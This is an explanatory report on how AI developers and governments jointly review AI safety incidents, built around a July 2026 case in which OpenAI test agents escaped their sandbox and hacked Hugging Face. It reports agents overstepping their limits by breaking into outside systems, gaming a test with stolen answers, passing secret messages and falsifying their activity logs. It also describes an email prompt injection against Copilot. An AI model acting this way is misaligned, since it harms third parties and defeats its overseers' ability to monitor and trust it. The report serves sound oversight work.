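# Shared post-incident review of AI safety events by developers and government bodies

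## What shared post-incident review is and who takes part

In a shared post-incident review, the company that developed an AI system and a government body examine a failure of that system together, after the immediate danger has passed, to find out what happened, why, and what should change. Neither can do this well alone, because the developer holds most of the evidence, including the model itself, while the government body has legal powers and a public mandate, and may have seen similar failures at other companies. Transport investigators have worked in roughly this way for decades. In AI, most elements of such a process exist somewhere, but hardly anyone has combined them.

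### Incidents, near misses and reviews

An incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system caused harm or an unauthorised effect. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident, but something stopped it or it happened to do no harm. Suppose an agent (an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps with little human direction) tries to reach a computer outside its test environment. If a network control blocks the attempt, that is a near miss. If the agent gets through and changes a file, that is an incident even if the change does no harm.

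Writers disagree about whether an event must cause harm to count as an "incident". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and call those that cause harm "harm events". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same disagreement across the field. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm and statutes set their own thresholds.

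Whether to include near misses matters because in other fields they far outnumber harms. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents have similar proportions. If they do, a system that collects only harm events misses most of the incidents it could learn from.

Once an incident is contained, a post-incident review examines in a structured way what happened, why, and what should change. The review is shared when the developer and a government body both contribute evidence or analysis. A company's own post-mortem does not qualify, and neither does an investigation by private experts whom the company invites in.

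### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models with some safeguards switched off. Agents trying to solve the test got out of their isolated environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their own research systems. The next day they connected it with the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. By 29 July OpenAI was working with the security firm CrowdStrike and two research organisations,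 METR and Redwood Research, according to an update to its first statement (OpenAI, 2026). On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a separate 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood estimated that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack.

Even where this case begins and ends is debatable. OpenAI also recounts unauthorised agent activity from May onwards, and a compromise of its own infrastructure on 19 July that it treats as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as an open problem to decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. A review that starts with the attack in July may well find different causes from one that starts with the first odd behaviour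 in May.

### Four activities that are not review

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models). *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a workshop on 14 May 2026 at NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes the three activities by purpose, timing, direction and participants.

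Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Any of these groups can share with any other, and they don't need to wait for an incident. For example, one developer may warn the others about a new way to bypass models' safeguards. The Forum maintains channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

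Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority, within a fixed period, that a qualifying incident has occurred. The notice goes one way, usually from industry to government. The authority may learn very little about why the incident happened, and a company can file a complete report on time without anyone examining the event afterwards.

Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it in real time. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI both rebuilt compromised machines. Hugging Face also revoked the affected credentials, and OpenAI shut down the internal research model that had driven most of the attack. Response and review need many of the same records, but responders want to wipe and rebuild a compromised machine quickly, while reviewers want to keep a copy of it as it was.

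The NIST workshop slides have no heading for review. Review would need one under the Forum's criteria because it begins after containment, concerns a particular event, and requires information to flow both ways. Two of the Forum's warnings still apply to review. Reporting deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, and an information-sharing scheme should not accidentally trigger reporting duties. Both recommendations would suit the Forum's member companies, which is a reason for some caution, but they are sensible. A developer will talk to officials less often if it suspects that every conversation may count as a legal notification.

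Enforcement, also missing from the slides, determines whether someone broke the law and what should follow. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other events. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, citing NBC News, reported in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted more than 80 such incidents to investigators and made only 27 public. If that is right, enforcement brought out facts that OpenAI had not published voluntarily. But a court can decide whether a company is liable without working out why its agents behaved as they did, and a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to be careful about what it says in a review.

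### Who takes part, and what each one holds

The developer has nearly everything a reviewer would ask for. It has the model, the training data, and transcripts that record each agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool use and outputs. It can run the model again, and it employs the people who saw the alerts and decided how to respond. But it is not independent when it reviews its own conduct. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and left the question of how it handles such incidents to a separate internal review.

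A developer also has limited visibility beyond its own network, so an affected third party can supply evidence the developer lacks. Hugging Face's staff used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. Commercial AI models refused to process the attack commands in the log, so the staff switched to an openly available model on their own machines. They still could not tell whose agents were involved. The two companies worked that out by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its responders had preserved, and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage.

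After that, Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's goodwill to learn the rest of what had happened. On 25 July its chief executive, Clement Delangue, was still publicly asking OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Third-party evaluators such as METR bring technical skill and some independence. They can also compare companies. METR, for example, had documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But evaluators cannot require a company to give them access. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the period to be examined and could redact non-public information from the published text. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation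 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that worry about discouraging future invitations influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

A government evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute, tests models, usually by agreement with the developer and without power to punish. It has a public mandate and may see models from several companies. Its lack of punitive power can be an advantage. Wei and Heim report that in other industries, agencies without regulatory authority tend to earn more trust from those who report to them, and that regulators sometimes have an incentive to avoid soliciting reports that would make them look bad. But this lack of power also means that a developer can turn the evaluator away.

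A regulator is harder to refuse because, depending on the statute, it can require reports, demand documents and impose penalties. But it may struggle to make sense of what it receives, since this incident alone left over a thousand very long transcripts. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, argued that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the attack and OpenAI's conduct.

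An investigation board modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board would separate the power to investigate from the power to punish. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate. It lets outside experts and the companies involved take part, and Wei and Heim note that companies have a reason to accept because they gain access to information about the accident. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body for AI that could compel documents and testimony and work with evaluators like METR. Until one exists, American reviewers have to gather evidence, expertise and legal authority from separate institutions, each of which can withhold some of what it has.

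### Seven design choices, and the one that leads to review

Anyone designing such a system has to decide more than who takes part. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare, and sorted the design choices into seven dimensions. They studied reporting rather than review, but most reviews would start from reports. The right-hand column below applies the dimensions to the Hugging Face incident. The legal facts come from *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

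| Dimension | Options | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | OpenAI's report offered lessons; California's suit seeks accountability |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, outside parties, companies, employees, governments | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI told Hugging Face and EU authorities |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | A safety failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face |
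| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard (a flaw), situation (the flaw meets the outside world), near miss or harm event | A harm event, with many failed attempts alongside it |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Below California's mandatory threshold, according to state officials |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open, though OpenAI withheld the name of one other affected service |
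| Post-reporting action | Information sharing, information disclosure, audit or regulatory action | EU rules did not require an independent outside investigation |

The choices constrain one another. Learning and accountability usually require opposite designs, since people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, and Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both. Anonymity protects an employee who reports, but it can make a follow-up investigation impossible because investigators cannot ask the employee for more information. Whether an event is classed as a safety or a security problem also matters, since different agencies often handle the two. Wei and Heim take safety to mean protecting outsiders from the AI system and security to mean protecting the system from outsiders. The July attack was a safety failure for the company whose agents escaped and an ordinary security breach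 for the company they broke into, so two authorities could each have received half the case.

Post-reporting action is the most important dimension for shared review because it determines whether anyone examines the events that are reported. The other six determine which events an authority hears about, from whom and on what terms. In the safety research that Wei and Heim draw on, a report leads to investigation and analysis, then to changes, and then to checks on whether the changes work. None of their own four options is quite a joint investigation by the reporting company and the authority that receives the report. The closest is an audit, in which one party inspects the other.

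GovAI points out that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face incident, but that the EU regime still does not require anyone to commission an independent investigation, or developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI wants governments to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Such a requirement would not settle how to conduct the investigations. As of 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus on how to investigate AI incidents, or even on how to classify them.

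## How a review begins: detection, notification and thresholds

A government body can help review an incident only if it knows about it, and reporting laws have so far been a poor source of that information. GovAI points out that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had broken into, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting. For a report to be made under these laws, somebody has to notice the event, trace it to a particular developer's model, decide that it meets the legal definition, and send a notice. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how much can go wrong in this process.

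### From the first alert to the notice

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in first. It had already stopped the attack without help by the time OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, the news site Mission Local notes, but its response was not strong enough to prevent the attack.

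The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, is meant to help them learn of more incidents. Signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. This could have helped in July, when Hugging Face published its disclosure four days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI had just been running hacking tests, so it had good reason to read the disclosure closely.

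The legal deadline does not start until somebody connects the incident to the developer's model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident that involves one of its models. A developer that takes three months to recognise that its own agents were involved in a break-in elsewhere has therefore not missed the deadline. Such a delay is realistic. In a separate event described by Mission Local, autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters tied the event to OpenAI only in September.

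Victims can report to California too, since SB 53 lets any member of the public do so. But the state's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, while it can choose whether to review those from the public. The report also has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which Hugging Face could hardly have done in mid-July, when it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

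Classification is the weakest step, because the developer does it alone and has an interest in the outcome. If the company concludes that an event falls outside the definition, the state receives no report to check. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that the law is circular, because SB 53 makes reporting depend on whether a model deceived its developer or whether the risk to the public has grown, and finding out often requires an investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee of the California Assembly, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of reports could mean that no incident qualified, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that they broke the law.

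The penalties are modest. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but are not subject to the penalty.

A compliant notice may contain very little. California's SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Code of Practice calls for much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis, which identifies the underlying conditions that produced the incident. A reviewer can begin with that information, but one who receives only the Californian notice must first ask the company for the rest, and SB 53 does not give the Office of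 Emergency Services investigative power to compel an answer.

Companies have published little about how they would handle any of this. Before the July attack, the Future of Life Institute compared developers and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### Who must report what, and how fast

Five regimes matter most for frontier developers, and they are at different stages. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so as of December 2026 its reporting duty does not yet bind anyone. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office gave the reporting deadline as 72 hours. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced his AI Incident Reporting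 Act in the House in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which cites Reuters.

| Regime | Who must report | What counts | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Four categories; three require death, injury or catastrophic damage | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
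| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | The same four categories | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (among existing state laws by July 2026) | Frontier developers | The same four categories | A state agency |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (duties apply since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. Under the Code: first report in 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |
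| Moran bill (introduced June 2026) | Developers of advanced AI | Attempts to evade oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine operators' control; unauthorised access to model weights; potential chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats | Department of Commerce within seven days of discovery; Commerce tells Congress within 48 hours in the gravest cases |

The 48-hour deadline in Moran's bill applies to the Commerce Department, not the company. He wants to give lawmakers an early warning. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had included a similar reporting duty in a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, but Moran thinks a separate bill has a better chance of passing.

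A federal law could also change what California receives. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, even if it does not require any report to California. A company could then satisfy California law by reporting only to the federal government, and the state would depend on the federal government to pass the information on.

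### The Hugging Face incident under each definition

Arnold and Llerena write that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. The definition covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
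- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July attack injured nobody, which rules out the entries on weights and on loss of control. It came closer to meeting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. The agents did both. But the definition also sets a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion, and nothing public suggests that Hugging Face's losses came close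 to that amount.

That leaves deception, where the law is hard to apply. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but one could also say that they simply used every available means of solving the task. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evaluation exception probably doesn't apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill. KQED described the exception too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The remaining element, materially increased catastrophic risk, seems to Arnold and Llerena the hardest to satisfy, because limited financial damage at one company is far less serious than mass injury.

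The incident probably fell below California's threshold, though the case was closer than the state suggested. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing of 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later, METR and Redwood Research published their analysis. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This is much better evidence of deception than Arnold and Llerena had, and it had not yet been published when Snow spoke. It doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. But a state that has to classify incidents before it sees the evidence will sometimes classify them wrongly, and SB 53 provides for amended reports only if the developer has already filed a report.

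Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, like California's law, defines a serious incident by its consequences, but it sets no minimum number of casualties or $1 billion damage threshold. Serious harm to property is enough, and so is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which might include an exposure of personal data. Whether the July attack did either is debatable. Notification is much easier to justify under the Code of Practice, because Measure 9.3 gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and explicitly mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the Code, so if it learned on 20 July that its models had carried out the attack, it had until 25 July to report it.

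This explains how OpenAI could notify EU authorities of an event that California did not require it to report. In most cases, California's test is whether anyone died or was hurt, while a serious breach of computer security also qualifies under the Code. The notification doesn't prove that the incident met the Act's definition, since a careful company may notify when it is unsure.

Moran's bill would have covered the attack most easily. As PYMNTS describes the bill, an attempt to evade oversight or bypass safeguards is reportable even if it fails and harms no one. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 27 July to tell the Commerce Department. Whether Congress was then notified within 48 hours would have depended on how severe the department judged the attack to be.

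### What a harm threshold leaves out

Arnold and Llerena object to the state laws on the grounds that the government will already know about an incident by the time 50 people are dead, and this objection is hard to answer. Reports are most useful when officials learn something from them that they would not otherwise learn, which usually means reports of events without visible harm. If Hugging Face's defences had stopped every agent at the first attempt, OpenAI's test environment would still have failed in the same way, and reviewers would have had nearly the same lessons to learn. But there would have been nothing to report under the three harm-based categories of SB 53.

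Under the heading of the act's reporting chapter that covers weight theft, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone is killed or injured. If a foreign intelligence service copied the most capable model in the world and no one was hurt, the developer would have no duty under that heading to tell the state. The California Legislature used a slightly wider definition in the act's whistleblower chapter, where a theft of model weights also counts if it causes any loss of property.

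The harm requirement also excludes most incidents in testing, because a dangerous tendency is least likely to have hurt anyone yet when it appears in a laboratory test. SB 53 does not exempt testing as such. It applies from the moment a developer starts to train a frontier model, and the report has to mention internal use. The exception for evaluations excludes some of the remaining test incidents. This is sensible when developers deliberately provoke deception in order to study it, since a state office does not need a notice each time such an experiment succeeds. But the exception works badly when a test of one dangerous behaviour produces another that nobody planned.

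SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries might cover some of what the incident reports miss, but they need not describe any particular event. Developers submit both kinds of document to the Office of Emergency Services, whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the confidential submission process. SB 53 authorises the state to forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not give it the same authority for the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because information relevant to national security is most likely to appear first in internal use.

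California's Office of Emergency Services has defended SB 53's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for ordinary security problems, such as a hack of an AI company's payroll system. But a company's own models breaking into someone else's servers is much rarer, and it is close to the legislature's stated concerns, which include AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers listed in the preamble.

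Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that *could* get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would extend the requirement to near misses. But OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor rather than a duty to report, and its description fits the July attack so closely that a new kind of incident might fall outside it.

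### The seven changes GovAI proposes

GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, goes further than any of these. Two of its seven recommendations would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Either change alone would leave a large gap. A law that covered testing but still required injury would have missed the July attack, as would a law that covered near misses only after a model's public release.

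The brief also calls for more reliable attribution of agents, so that a victim or investigator can tell whose system was responsible. This might be the most useful change for the least legal effort. Hugging Face spent days defending itself against agents it could not identify, and quick identification would in practice bring forward every deadline that depends on discovery. A related recommendation would specify which data developers must preserve, because a company could otherwise report on time but have already lost the records a review needs.

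The remaining three recommendations deal with what follows a report. Kara wants mandatory independent investigations of serious cases, and wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which are legal promises that limit how authorities can use information reported in good faith. Developers would also have to plan fixes for the failures they find, and someone would check that they carry out the plan and would share the lessons across the industry. These proposals depend on the wider threshold, because nobody can order an independent investigation of a near miss that the company was free to keep to itself.

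### The case against reporting everything

A broad reporting duty could overwhelm the office that receives the reports. On a smaller scale, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports of 547 incidents in September 2023, about five per incident, and its editors had to read and match them, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). Those incidents were conspicuous enough for journalists to write about. Near misses inside a developer would be far more numerous, since a single test can run hundreds of agents that each make many blocked attempts. State agencies also tend to lack the expertise to tell a trivial attempt from an alarming one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still treated how California should triage incident information as an open design choice in November, more than ten months after SB 53 took effect.

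Vague thresholds further increase the number of reports. "Deception" and "loss of control" have no settled technical meaning, so a company that has to report every near miss of that kind will not know which events qualify and may well report defensively. A large developer in California risks $1 million for omitting a report but nothing for filing a useless one, so its lawyers would sensibly send the office anything that might qualify and reveal as little as possible in each report.

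The worst effect could be that companies look less hard for problems, because a duty that begins with discovery gives them a reason not to discover any. Arnold and Llerena, who favour wider reporting, concede that if only a risk assessment can trigger the duty, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or not at all. This is especially serious for near misses. A victim may expose a break-in that the developer failed to notice, but usually only the developer can see an attempt that its own controls blocked.

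Voluntary reporting doesn't solve the problem either. Dixon and Frase found that in US healthcare, where reporting was largely voluntary, incidents were missing and the data couldn't be compared. In cybersecurity, they found the government moving from voluntary standards towards mandates. They concluded that AI needs a mandatory channel for defined incidents, a voluntary one for events outside the definition, and a public one for journalists, watchdogs and people affected, all with a common minimum set of information. They wrote in 2024, before the American state laws existed. SB 53 has since adopted part of their proposal. It requires developers to report defined incidents, gives the public a reporting channel, and encourages developers to report incidents involving less capable models.

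Combining channels fills gaps but does not by itself reduce the number of reports. Arnold and Llerena's suggestions would help more with that. They would match the reporting burden to the threshold, requiring only a brief notice for a wide range of events and detailed disclosure for a narrow one. During an emergency, a company could send a brief notice and follow it with a full account once it has contained the damage. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports, and companies could anonymise and aggregate some of them. This approach would also meet the Frontier Model Forum's concern, from its workshop slides, that deadlines should leave time for analysis.

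The objections are therefore much stronger against some near misses than others. When an agent has had an unauthorised effect on a system outside its developer's control, a mandatory report seems easy to justify, whether or not anyone can measure the harm. The victim can check the company's account, and such events are not yet so common that reading the reports would overwhelm anybody. A small office could manage even the more than 80 incidents at OpenAI cited in the California complaint, which cover a wider class of events. Attempts that a company's own controls stopped are better suited to periodic counts, with companies volunteering details of the unusual ones. Wei and Heim include evaluating safety measures among the uses of incident data, and for that purpose an authority would learn more from the number of blocked attempts and how close they came to succeeding than from hundreds of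 separate notices.

Under a rule like this, OpenAI would have had to report the July attack without first deciding whether its agents had meant to deceive anyone. The authority would still need the power to ask for more information. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers because officials often cannot know which details they need until after a serious event.

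## How investigators establish what happened and why

Once someone has reported an incident, investigators preserve the evidence, put events in order, establish which model or person did what, test competing explanations, look for root causes, and check whether the proposed fixes address them. In practice they move back and forth between these steps, because when they consider a new explanation they often have to look for records that nobody thought to save.

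### Preserving the records

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the evidence on agent incidents into three kinds:

- **Activity logs** hold everything that went into and came out of the agent, including its prompts, the web pages it read, its written reasoning and its actions. They also cover the scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools.
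- **System documentation and access** means records of how the developer trained, configured and updated the model and, in severe cases, access to the model itself.
- **Tool information** covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Most of this evidence can test only some explanations. Information about tools helps identify causes in the agent's environment, and design documents help identify causes in how the developer built the system. Transcripts of the model's reasoning and actions help identify both, as well as the agent's own errors. Transcripts are therefore the most useful evidence, but if a developer provides nothing else, investigators can't tell whether a recent update introduced the problem.

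Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues would include only part of it in the incident report: redacted logs, the exact model version, non-sensitive settings and a basic description of the tools. The developer would keep the complete logs and the record of changes, and provide them if investigators asked.

Investigators can use a developer's logs only if the developer still has them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of any storage. Under a 30-day limit, logs of the German website hijacking would have been deleted long before Reuters connected it to OpenAI. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set a default storage period, extend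 it when an investigation looks likely, and keep logs longer for agents that do risky work such as making purchases. GovAI's proposal that governments specify which data to preserve would make this a minimum standard.

Logs alone are often not enough to recreate an incident. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate a model's motives, suggests also keeping snapshots of the file system, since an agent's next step depends on the files it finds. Sidhu and colleagues would also keep organisational records, such as documentation of safeguards and of how staff approve or escalate decisions. Investigators can't assume that the logs are accurate, given that agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of theirs. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have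 started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### Building the timeline and attributing actions

Investigators build the timeline by merging timestamps from everyone involved. The main difficulty is knowing how widely to search. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet connection. It had found them by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They came across the set only because they were assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which turned up nothing else of similar severity.

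Investigators can easily attribute an action to a model when one agent works alone and the log records the model version, but this is harder when agents share information. If one agent finds a password and posts it, and another agent then uses it, investigators need records that link the post to the later action. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not support this kind of tracing.

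The timeline also has to include what people did, such as who configured the test, who approved it, and whether anyone saw an alert and ignored it. A critic quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* objects that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made an incident possible. A log can show when an alert arrived, but investigators usually have to interview staff to learn why nobody acted on it.

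Some of those people may work outside the developer. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a configuration error had left the internet connection open. Contractors hold their own records of such environments. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, for instance, the evaluation company Irregular describes an audit of its own tests. An investigation that used only the developer's files could miss how the error arose.

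### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields like aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. They propose three groups of factors that contribute to incidents involving AI agents.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding. Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page with malicious text. System and contextual factors produce cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks information, misunderstands it, makes a bad choice, or carries out a good choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws visible in the agent's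 output, without claiming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, involved factors from every group. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The scaffolding failed to filter the instructions (system), and Copilot had access to an inbox that strangers could write to (context). The cognitive error remains unclear. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognized the text as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories explain what happened but omit the logs and reasoning that could settle this.

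### A fault tree for an invented incident

Suppose a developer tests whether an agent can fill in insurance claims on a mock website, and the agent submits a false claim on an insurer's live website. To build a fault tree, investigators start from this event and work backwards. At each step, they ask whether several conditions all had to hold (an AND gate) or whether any one of them was enough (an OR gate).

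The top of this tree is an AND gate with three branches. The test machine could reach the live site (A), the agent submitted the form there (B), and nothing stopped the submission (C). Each branch divides at an OR gate into possible causes.

| Possible cause | Group | Evidence | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Staff set up the network filter wrongly | Context | Configuration records | Developer, or the contractor that built the test |
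| A2. Staff opened the connection for another job and forgot to close it | Context | Change records, interviews | Developer only |
| B1. The task contained the live address by mistake | Context | Text of the task | Developer or contractor |
| B2. The agent took the live site for the mock one | Cognitive error | Transcript, reruns | Developer; an outsider in part, if the model is public |
| B3. The agent recognised the live site and submitted anyway | Cognitive error | Transcript, reruns | Developer; an outsider in part, if the model is public |
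| C1. The scaffolding had no approval step for forms | System | System documentation | Developer only |
| C2. A monitor raised an alert and nobody acted in time | No obvious group | Alert records, interviews | Developer only |

The insurer can confirm the event from its server log, which has the time, the content of the form and the network address that sent it. The log proves that a connection existed and may identify the developer, but investigators can't use it to distinguish between the causes under B, and it contains nothing about C. An outsider could test whether the public version of the model confuses copies of the two websites, but the version under test may have been different. The framework also has no natural place for C2, the slow response by staff, because its groups describe the agent and its surroundings.

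Suppose the records point to A1, B1 and C1. All three are root causes, because removing any one would have prevented the false claim. To use invented numbers, if the connection is open in 2% of tests, the agent tries to submit a live form in 10% of those, and nothing stops it in half of those attempts, the event happens in 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.001 of tests. Halving any of the three rates halves the total, so the choice between fixes depends on what else each one prevents. Closing the connection also prevents every other unauthorised action on the internet, while correcting the address prevents only this mistake.

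If the evidence instead suggests that an agent knowingly acted on a real company's website, investigators have to explain why, and configuration records are not much help with that.

### METR's questions and the access they need

On 28 July 2026 METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a proposal for investigating cases like the Hugging Face attack. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask what underlying "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment led to them. The table pairs METR's questions with the access that would help answer each.

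| | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
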